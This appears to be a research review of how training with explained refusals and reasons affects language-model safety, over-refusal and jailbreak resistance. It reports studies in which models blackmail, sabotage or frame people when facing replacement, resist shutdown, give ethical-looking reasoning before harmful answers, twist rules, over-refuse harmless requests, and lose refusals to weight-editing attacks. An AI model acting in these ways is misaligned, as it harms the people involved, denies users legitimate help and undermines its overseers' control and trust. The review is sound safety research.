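All 15 models answered more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones when trained to reflect before responding. Training on GPT-4's reflections barely changed compliance with plainly harmful requests, while training on the models' own reflections raised it slightly. Si and colleagues did not test disguised requests, so their study can't show whether these gains come with weaker resistance to attacks.

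The models' own reflections probably contained little about harm, because Si and colleagues elicited them by showing each base model five examples, all on harmless topics, in which the reflection just restated the request ("This query asks for..."). They still raised the answer rate on XSTest by 11 points, so some of the benefit must come from working out what the user wants before choosing how to begin. GPT-4's reflections added 6 more points, either because they gave better reasons or because they were better written.

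All 200 reflections in the training data led to a refusal. Even so, after fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B answered a question about killing a Python process by noting that this was a programming operation and explaining how to do it. The control version apologized and advised the user to follow the law. A version trained with reflections in only half the refusals advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer.

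Some of the control's stock replies run to several sentences and mention the law or the model's programming, which makes them closer to explained refusals with generic reasons than to bare refusals. Si and colleagues also didn't match the control replies for length. They checked over-refusal by searching for stock phrases and then having people read the replies, which avoids the worst errors of phrase searches. Their conclusion that larger models benefit more needs some care, because with GPT-4's reflections, the 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 answered fewer XSTest look-alikes than the 8B versions did, although they had also started lower.

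### RATIONAL

In *Safety is Not Only About Refusal*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on disguised requests, which neither of these projects did. Using a method called RATIONAL, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct write reasoning for 3,465 requests from SORRY-Bench, rewritten in 11 ways, such as with slang, role play or appeals to an expert. They prompted it to examine the intent, ethics and likely impact of each request and then reject it. They gave it the same instruction for XSTest's unsafe prompts, and for XSTest's safe questions they had it explain why each question was harmless and deserved an answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on the results.

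For testing, Zhang and colleagues held back three of the ten instructions on each SORRY-Bench topic. The success rate of attacks on Mistral fell from 67.4 to 0.7 per cent for role-play versions of these instructions, and from 25.2 to 1.5 per cent for versions with expert endorsements. The model had already seen the topics and styles of disguise, though not these requests, so HarmBench is a better test of unfamiliar disguises. On HarmBench, the success rate fell from 64 per cent to zero for attacks that use optimized strings of text, and from 40 to 4 per cent for attacks that another model repeatedly rewrites.

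The method also worked on CoCoNot, a separate collection of requests whose safety category was not used in training. The share of unacceptable replies in that category fell from 26.0 to 0.5 per cent for Mistral and from 11.7 to 1.0 per cent for Llama. The harmless look-alikes also came from CoCoNot, because XSTest was already in the training data. Adding XSTest's safe questions to that data made Mistral answer more of the look-alikes, but both trained models still answered fewer than the original assistants.

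RATIONAL has no control model trained on bare refusals. Zhang and colleagues compared their models with the original assistants and with a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful content. Training on thousands more refusals of disguised requests would probably have made the models safer even without reasoning, so the drop from 67.4 to 0.7 per cent doesn't measure how much the reasoning helped.

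In a more informative ablation, they trained Mistral on about 3,000 ordinary instructions, each with reasoning about why it was fine to comply, and no refusals. Attack success fell from 28.9 per cent to zero on requests in slang, and from 67.4 to 11.1 per cent on role play. But logical appeals still worked 26.7 per cent of the time, as before, and expert endorsements worked slightly more often. Practice at reasoning about requests seems to be enough for a model to recognise a harmful request in odd wording, but not to spot a bad argument. This also makes it more likely that general reasoning practice accounts for part of the gains that Wang and colleagues found.

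### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

An ablation by Wang and colleagues shows that a model may not give the reply that matches the decision it reasoned its way to, although Zhang and colleagues assume that this reply follows almost automatically. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a small Llama model on 800 harmful requests, adding one part of the guidelines at a time. On the role-play prompts, the refusal-only control failed 31.5 per cent of the time, and a model with step-by-step reasoning alone failed 30.0 per cent of the time. Adding reflection with safety scores lowered the rate to 11.0 per cent, and also making the model check its lowest score before replying lowered it to 4.5 per cent.

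In one example, a model without the final check gave its planned reply a safety score of 0.0 but sent it anyway. It had identified the harm, but nothing in its training made its reply depend on that judgement. For coded messages, however, step-by-step reasoning alone cut failures from 50.0 to 2.5 per cent, so the final check matters much more for some disguises than others.

Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) had already described this kind of mismatch in *Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models*. They put fine-tuned models through role-playing exercises designed to bring out misconduct and compared the reasoning with the final output. Some models stopped writing out their reasoning, and others wrote ethical-looking reasoning followed by unethical answers. They call both reason-based deception. The mismatch alone doesn't prove deception, though, since Wang and colleagues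 reduced something similar just by adding a final check to the training examples.

They also compared two ways of responding to misconduct within a conversation. An explicit rebuttal, which openly objects to the conduct, was significantly better than a polite refusal at preventing the misconduct from recurring in later turns, and it almost eliminated the mismatch between reasoning and answers. A rebuttal is closer to an explained refusal, and a polite refusal to a bare one. But this result doesn't establish that rebuttals are also better training data, because it concerns the effect of an earlier reply that is still in the model's context, and the models tested are now old.

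### Later replications and failures

Attempts to reproduce deliberative alignment on open models have worked well for plain harmful requests and less well for disguised ones. *STAIR* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports scores on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests with a best score of 1. Adding deliberative alignment to a distilled DeepSeek R1 model raised its score from 0.56 to 0.98 on plain requests, and from 0.30 to 0.58 when another model repeatedly rewrote the requests. Open-o1's score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 on plain requests, but only from 0.34 to 0.38 on rewritten ones.

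Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, ran a much larger test, with seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller assistants as students. They used requests that *STAR-1* (2025) had sorted into eight safety categories, each with a written policy based on those of leading AI companies. The success rate of attacks that repeatedly rewrote the request fell from 88 to 68 per cent for a 1B Llama student and from 68 to 18 per cent for a 7B Qwen student. These figures compare each student with the original assistant, so they don't show whether training on bare refusals to the same requests would have helped as much.

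Larger teachers gave safer replies but did not always produce safer students. Weak teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. A 14B Qwen student lost about half its score on maths and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5B teacher. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the choice of model to write the reasoning can decide whether the method works.

Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight replies to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's first reply was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe, which is a stronger result than finding one safe reply in 128. The unsafe replies resembled what the student would have produced before the safety training, even though they included reasoning. Choosing the reply that least resembled the original model's output lowered attack success by 28 to 35 per cent on three tests, but it also lowered general knowledge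 scores by 11 per cent, a considerable drop.

Reasoning-based training can also sharply increase over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a distilled DeepSeek R1 model with 7 billion parameters before and after two kinds of safety training made for reasoning models. The original model refused 1.6 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 36.4 per cent after training on STAR-1's data and 41.2 per cent after training with a method called SafePath. Both safety-trained versions refused every harmful request that appeared directly in a long document, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments.

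These figures have a different baseline from Si and colleagues' results, which seem to show the opposite. Si and colleagues compared refusals with and without reflection, in models that all learned to refuse during the experiment. The R1 model hardly over-refused at the start, so almost any safety training might have made it do so more, and nobody trained it on bare refusals for comparison. Together, the results suggest that refusals with reasoning cause less over-refusal than stock apologies do, but still cause some.

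*Reasoned Safety Alignment* uses 80,000 examples to teach a model to draft a direct answer in its reasoning, judge whether the draft is safe, and only then decide whether to show it. The trained model strongly resisted attacks and over-refused less. For a harmful request, however, the draft may contain the dangerous detail, so the method's safety depends on the reasoning staying hidden.

OpenAI shifted the focus of safety training in its later reasoning models from whether to refuse to whether the output is safe. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking had the newer safe-completion training. For a fair comparison, the researchers also trained two smaller models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, so that only the kind of safety training differed. A study of reasons in refusals would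 need a similar pair, in which one model reasons before it refuses and the other reads text of equal length that gives no reason.

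## Teaching models the reasons behind good conduct

Developers also use examples to teach good conduct other than refusing users. Many models now work as agents, which receive a goal and tools, such as access to an email account, and take many steps without a person approving each one. An agent may have a chance to misbehave that no user asked it to take, such as blackmailing someone who plans to shut it down. Developers can train a model on examples of passing up such chances, and these examples, like refusals, can come with or without reasons.

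In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that giving reasons makes this training carry over much better to new situations. Another group tested one of the methods in September and found that a few contrary examples undo much of the effect. These experiments are only indirectly relevant to refusals, because an agent that decides against blackmail is judging its own options rather than a user's request. The researchers therefore mostly did not measure over-refusal or resistance to disguised requests. But the training problem is the same, because a few thousand examples of good conduct are consistent with many different rules.

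### Examples of passing up a temptation

Anthropic had earlier placed models in a fictional company, where they read emails saying that they were about to be replaced and that the person in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out. Most of the experiments on teaching reasons used Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured misconduct as the average rate over three such scenarios, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22 per cent before the extra training.

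Researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 replies in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. The misconduct rate fell only to 15 per cent, even though every example showed the right choice.

They then had the model write new replies with an extra paragraph in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and deleted that paragraph before training. The best version described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. Training on the new replies cut misconduct to about 3 per cent. Deliberative alignment also deletes its policy text before training, but Kutasov and colleagues switched off the model's hidden reasoning, so the reasons were in the reply itself, as they are in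 an explained refusal.

The model gave some reasons even without the added paragraph. In one published reply written without it, an agent that inspects boat propellers learns that colleagues want it to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its reply on vessel safety and the coming contest with the rival, then refuses in one sentence because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a reply written with the added paragraph, an agent facing an unfair performance measure works through its obligations. It says changing the data would falsify records, and decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

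The fall from 15 to 3 per cent therefore comes from comparing brief ethical reasoning with fuller ethical reasoning. None of the datasets consisted of replies that gave no reason, so the experiment has no equivalent of a bare refusal. The added paragraph may also have changed what the agent did, since raising a complaint openly is better conduct than leaving a rival alone. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset and got similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the cause but not the length of the replies.

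Training on scenarios so close to the test also had limited value. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, reports that this training did not improve results on the company's separate automated assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

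### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues wanted training data that looked nothing like the test, so they had the model advise users on their dilemmas rather than act itself. In their "difficult advice" dataset, a user asks what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid says that attackers are exploiting a rule requiring human approval before any defence affects more than 10 per cent of the network. The architect asks what the limit should be. The model declines to name a number because the choice depends on details it doesn't have and should be made by the people who run the grid. It then suggests a tiered system, faster approval procedures and questions to ask about an earlier blackout. This resembles an explained refusal with an alternative, although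 the request was legitimate and the model gave substantial help.

Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The table gives the misconduct rates for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Temptation declined, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Temptation declined with fuller ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
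| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the users' messages | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the replies | 19% |

The model trained on advice also did best on overall misconduct in an older version of the automated assessment. This is better evidence that the model learned a general lesson than its rate on the three scenarios, because the assessment covers situations the researchers had not set out to fix.

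The last row of the table makes it harder to credit the reasons for the improvement, because the advice barely helped without a rewriting step. The model first drafted every reply in the dataset with instructions to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then read the whole conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it as closely as possible.

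Rewriting can change the advice and its tone, length and detail as well as the reasons. The drafts must already have contained some reasons, since the instructions encouraged them, yet they left misconduct at 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the dataset works because it teaches ethical reasoning. To test this, they would need a version in which Claude improves the advice just as much but removes the explanations.

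### A small test of what the added text does

Two outside researchers, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), ran something close to that test on much smaller models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They began with a habit that has no moral content, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on boxed answers to maths questions and checked whether it also boxed its answers to other prompts, such as requests for gift ideas.

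The model boxed its final answer 10.3 per cent of the time after training on the examples alone. When every training reply also stated that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. But an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5 per cent. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, with the weakest giving 21.5 per cent. The researchers have no explanation for this effect, which could also distort other comparisons between a short reply and the same reply with more text. The boxing sentence also states a rule without giving a reason for it.

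Part of the effect comes from the model acting consistently with what it has just written. When de la Fuente and Conmy removed the boxed answer from the training loss and trained the model only on the surrounding text, it still boxed 97.4 per cent of its answers to other questions. This supports putting the reason before the decision in a refusal.

They then studied two traits, concern for animals and a desire to avoid being shut down. GPT-4.1 wrote replies showing each trait, then rewrote them to make the reasons for it more explicit. In a third version, it kept the practical advice but replaced those reasons with ordinary ones, such as cost or convenience. Models trained on this third version showed both traits more weakly. All the replies gave reasons of some kind, so the result suggests that it matters which reasons a model learns, not just whether it learns to give them.

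The shutdown experiment also shows that explained examples can spread bad conduct as effectively as good conduct. The model trained on the most explicit reasons resisted shutdown most strongly in new situations. When it played a university help-desk assistant during a change of accounts, it kept recommending that the university leave it running, even after the user had repeatedly asked for only a short incident note.

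GPT-4.1's explanations produced stronger traits than explanations the small model wrote for itself, but they lowered the small model's score more on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The same trade-off may apply to explained refusals, because researchers usually have a larger model write the reasons, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

### Documents and stories about the model's values

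Kutasov and colleagues also taught reasons without any example replies, by training base models on text that resembles ordinary web pages. Some of these documents discussed the constitution in the form of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts. Others were short stories about AI characters who behave well, with narration explaining how they think and why they make their choices. With a large mixture of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the texts were not about blackmail.

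The approach resembles SafeLM's Moral Education texts, which also replace conversations with articles about principles. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by turning each document into a user question and an assistant answer. The documents taught the model what the constitution says better than the conversations did. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a base model learns in pretraining to treat documents as a source of facts, whereas conversations mostly teach it how to use facts it already has.

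The stories are weak evidence that teaching reasons in particular improves conduct. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of them to show good mental health, with characters who set boundaries and take criticism calmly. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well, and they did not compare stories that narrate a character's reasons with stories that only describe its actions.

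A small Claude model trained on the documents began reinforcement learning better behaved than one that was not, and it stayed better behaved throughout. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, cites *Teaching Claude Why* when arguing that models may benefit from learning the reasons for good conduct.

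### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a different group from the one that tested SafeLM, studied how documents change what a model learns from later examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and Claude's constitution is one. Their method has two steps after pretraining:

1. Train the base model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec, including the reasons for its rules.
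2. Fine-tune it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

Suppose the fine-tuning conversations show an assistant that prefers cream cheese to Brie. The preference might reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or just a taste in cheese, and the conversations don't show which. Bare refusals are ambiguous because of the same underdetermination problem.

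Li and colleagues wrote two specs for the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the American culture documents took more pro-American positions on political questions. Similarly, training a model on an article that explains why an assistant won't help with forgery could affect what the model learns from bare refusals later in training.

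They then tried the method on misconduct like Claude's. Their spec discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a good end doesn't justify every means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges with a user, but the test put the model in charge of a company's email. There it learned that it might be replaced, and it could leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table gives the misconduct rates for two 32-billion-parameter models.

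| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is their version of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning stage. The documents improved on it greatly for Qwen2.5 and less for Qwen3. They also reduced the need for examples of reasoning. A model trained on the documents and then fine-tuned on plain replies did better than one fine-tuned on replies with reasoning but not trained on the documents.

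More fine-tuning data narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough examples of reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents. The documents are therefore most useful when examples are scarce, though the test could not distinguish the two methods once both scored nearly perfectly.

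### Reasons compared with more rules

Adding reasons to a spec makes it longer, so it might work better only because of its length. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. All the models received the same number of tokens of documents and fine-tuning data.

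Adding reasons to the rules and adding text that didn't explain them both lowered misconduct compared with the bare rules, so some of the benefit comes from simply saying more about each rule. The reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For instance, an agent might argue that a rule about protecting the company requires it to leak a document.

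| Spec | Qwen2.5, rules twisted | Qwen3, rules twisted |
|---|---|---|
| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is a fairer test of reasons than most experiments on refusals, because the alternative was just as long and as specific to the subject. The difference for Qwen3 is small, and Li and colleagues identified the twisting from the models' written reasoning, which may not match why they acted as they did. Still, it makes sense that a rule is harder to bend when the model has learned what it is for. A similar problem arises with refusals when a user argues that a harmful request is an exception, and nobody has yet tested whether specs with reasons help there.

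### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues looked for conditions under which training on documents fails. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. In one set of documents, the clerks follow a charter that assigns work by fixed criteria and ignores price, while in another they choose the cheapest crew. They trained models on one set or the other, and a control on unrelated text. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew.

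They tested the models on assignments where the two conflicted. The table gives the share of these assignments in which GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, chose the charter's crew. The documents totaled 190 million tokens.

| Fine-tuning examples | Unrelated text first | Charter documents first |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 37% | 90% |
| 2% fit only profit | 5% | 13% |
| 2% fit only the charter | 77% | 92% |
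| All fit only the charter | 98% | 98% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents raised charter-following from 37 to 90 per cent, as Li and colleagues' method is meant to do. But when 164 of the examples favoured profit, the rate fell to 13 per cent. Results were similar with smaller models, and expanding the documents to 1 billion tokens raised the rate only to 17 per cent. The effect was weaker in the other direction. When models were trained on documents about profit, including 2 per cent contrary examples reduced how often they made the profitable choice from 92 to 46 per cent.

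The training examples help explain the size of the fall. The 98 per cent that fit both motives give the model no information about which one to follow, so the only evidence comes from the 164 examples that contradict the charter. A clerk who maximizes profit gets every training example right, while one who follows the charter gets 2 per cent wrong, so the loss favours maximizing profit. In this setting, documents can determine which rule a model adopts when several fit the examples, but they cannot make it keep a rule that the examples contradict.

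The contaminated model's stated values also still matched the charter. It recalled the rules as well as the other model did, recited them when asked how it would choose a crew, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often. A developer who checked only its stated values would have missed the change. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in refusals, where a model rated its own planned reply as unsafe and sent it anyway.

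### Rules that no example demonstrated

Developers can't show a model every situation, so they hope it will apply rules it has only read about. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven criteria out of the fine-tuning examples, which otherwise all followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the missing criteria 53 per cent of the time if it had read documents about them and 19 per cent if it hadn't. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. Both models followed the demonstrated criteria almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

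Even this gain depended partly on examples inside the documents. About half the charter documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest only described the practice. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two missing criteria with more description, the gain shrank. In a separate test on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with ambiguous fine-tuning, the documents raised charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent with worked cases but only to 37 per cent without them, a gain about two thirds smaller. This suggests that moral-education texts would do more if they showed an assistant declining something as well as explaining the principle.

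They got a similar result with an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. GLM-4.5-Air first read about eight of the language's rules, then was fine-tuned on 1,024 examples built around four of them. The fine-tuning reduced its use of the other four rules from 75 to 50 per cent of test problems. The small Gemma model's use of them fell from 48 to 9 per cent.

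The type of later training also mattered. When Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments, a Gemma model trained on the charter followed it only slightly more often than the control. The charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew.

### What the disagreement turns on

The groups agree on the main result. Baines and colleagues tested the models released by Li and colleagues and measured misconduct for Qwen2.5 at 3 per cent with the documents and 48 per cent without them, close to the published figures. The groups disagree about how well the benefit holds up. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data with replies that broke the spec, misconduct rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model trained on the documents and from 44 to 65 per cent in the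 model trained without them. When they replaced 20 per cent, the documents no longer kept misconduct below its original level.

The documents lowered misconduct at every dose of contrary data, so someone comparing methods would still choose them. But a small error in the data multiplied misconduct by five, which would matter more to someone who needs a safe agent. Li and colleagues had reported that the method resists contrary examples, but their midtrained model began that test at about 50 per cent misconduct, far above the 5 per cent in their main result. Baines and colleagues point out that this left it little room to get worse.

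They also questioned the cheese result. For documents to determine what the examples mean, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues measured this with

interaction = T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly a model shows the value in question. Suppose a model takes pro-American positions 50 per cent of the time with neither, 60 per cent with the documents only and 55 per cent with the cheese conversations only. If the effects simply add up, the model with both will score 65 per cent. If it scores 75, the interaction is 10 points.

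Baines and colleagues ran the test on six models and both values. The interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 16 points for pro-American values and slightly negative for affordability. For Mistral-Nemo, it was 20 points for affordability and almost nothing for pro-American values. In some of the models, the documents taught the value directly and the cheese training added little. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. They trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs four times, so chance may explain part of the inconsistency.

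Much therefore depends on the training that follows the documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, and the gains lasted. By contrast, for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, including their reasons for not misbehaving, and then gave it reasoning training with no safety component. The stories improved the model's answers to questions that closely resembled them, but the improvement mostly faded in realistic conversations and did not appear when the model was tested as an agent. A model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs scored about as well on most of the realistic tests.

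Later training on harmless data can also undo some of what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training Li and colleagues' released Qwen3 models on general questions with Qwen3's own answers. At the worst point, the model trained without documents had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, and the one trained with documents had lost 39 per cent. They ran the experiment once per model. Mixing such general examples in from the start kept misconduct low and restored most of the science score lost in fine-tuning.

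The value of explaining a rule also depends on the kind of rule, so the experiments by Baines and colleagues show less about reasons than their results might suggest. Their charter includes a limit of three runs a week and a tie-break based on how many runs a crew has put off. The documents explain why clerks should apply the charter exactly, for instance so that auditors can check decisions, but a model that understood this perfectly could not work out that the limit is three. By contrast, someone who knows why blackmail is wrong can also see what is wrong with a threat that no rule mentions. Baines and colleagues tested how well documents instil rules and motives, but they did not compare a charter with reasons to one without, so their results don't show what the reasons add.

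### Effects on refusals

Only the shipping study among these experiments measured refusals. After training on the shipping documents, GLM-4.5-Air declined somewhat more of XSTest's safe questions than the original model did, and its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The documents had nothing to do with harmful requests, so midtraining may need a check for over-refusal even when its content is unrelated to refusals. Kutasov and colleagues report no refusal rates for the Claude models trained on advice, and a model that found an ethical dilemma in every request would do well on their tests but annoy its users.

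The results on contrary examples are probably the most useful for people assembling refusal data. A dataset that explains why an assistant declines to help with violence might also contain a refusal to explain how to kill a computer process. That refusal fits the rule "refuse if the request sounds violent" but contradicts the stated reason. In the shipping experiment, a 2 per cent share of contrary examples was enough to override the documents, although ordinary refusal data would usually also contain many correct answers to harmless requests that sound harmful, which would help offset the mistakes. Researchers could measure the effect of such mistakes by adding a known number of needless refusals to otherwise identical sets of bare and explained refusals.

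## What changes inside the model

The evidence so far comes from models' replies, but two models can refuse the same requests through different internal processes, and an edit that removes refusals from one may barely affect the other. By examining these processes, researchers may be able to tell whether training on reasons changes how a model arrives at a refusal or only what it writes afterwards.

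### Directions and probes

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually a few thousand, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions and look for directions in the space that track some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful.

The simplest method subtracts one average from another:

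r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (2, 0), so only the first number separates the groups. A new request at (2.8, 5) would look harmful, because its first number is close to 3.

A linear probe does a similar job but learns its direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total. Sam and colleagues found that probes separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly in models whose pretraining introduced safety text earlier. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

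*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported such a test in 2024 on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that some poses can strain the body.

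The researchers had caused this refusal, and the model then produced a reason that fit it, as SafeLM seemed to do in some of its needless refusals.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, with the safety-related ones lying closer together. But adding any of them changed behaviour in much the same way, and the differences mostly affected the style of the refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals based on danger with refusals based on ignorance. In a matched pair of prompts, adding the danger direction produced more talk of safety, and adding the ignorance direction produced more talk of what the model didn't know. Models therefore seem to have some separate internal representation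 of the kind of reason they give, in addition to a shared signal to refuse.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two further findings from 2025. Families of directions can control refusal, and models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A disguised request can suppress the refusal while leaving the signal of harm in place.

### Extended refusals

Anyone with a model's weights can alter them so that the model can no longer represent its refusal direction, and it then answers most harmful requests. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals make this easy by concentrating the signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, and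 ends with a short ethical justification. For example, the refusal of a question about email spoofing starts with an explanation of spoofing and, after declining, mentions identity theft and financial loss.

They added 5,711 ordinary examples, fine-tuned three small chat models on the mixture, and tampered with the original and fine-tuned versions. The table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

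| Model | Original, before tampering | Original, after | Extended refusals, before tampering | Extended refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The training reduced general ability only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Tampering then lowered the MMLU scores of the retrained Llama and the smaller Qwen by about 5 points, compared with about 1 point for their originals. It also made up to 11 per cent of the retrained models' replies incoherent, while the originals stayed fully coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the rest of the model. That would be useful in a defence,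 because an attacker would have to damage the model to remove its refusals.

The refusal rates may be too high, because the judge model sorted replies only into safe and unsafe. A tampered model that gave only the neutral overview, or produced nonsense, could count as refusing. A second classifier gave similar rates, between 89 and 95 per cent, but it also checked for unsafe content. The study did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it cannot rule out that the retrained models over-refuse.

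A larger problem is that the retrained models had seen thousands of refusals that the originals had not, so the extra safety training might explain part of the gain. The originals were also not trained only on bare refusals. The Llama 2 replies that the study reproduces open with "I cannot provide" and then mention ethics or privacy. For that model, the study comes closer to comparing two kinds of explained refusal, one of which opens with the topic.

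Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Tampering shrank it by 38 per cent in the original 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen but by only 13 per cent in the retrained one, and they argue that this difference explains why the defence works. Their Llama figures don't fit this explanation. The original Llama still had a distance of 83 after tampering but refused only a fifth of requests, while the retrained version had a distance of 75 before tampering and refused all of them. The distance evidently doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

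### Varied openings without reasons

An extended refusal begins with the subject of the request, so its first word varies much more than that of a stock apology. This alone could spread out the refusal signal, according to Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. The argument starts from the gradient on the last layer's activations when the model predicts the first token of a refusal:

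g = −w + (average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities)

Here w is the vector the model uses to score the correct first token. If every refusal begins with "I", w is the same each time, and training pushes the activations for every harmful request in roughly the same direction. Refusals that begin with different tokens push the activations in different directions.

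Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions the push acts in. For the first tokens of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. If 80 per cent of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and if 16 first tokens are equally common, it is 16.

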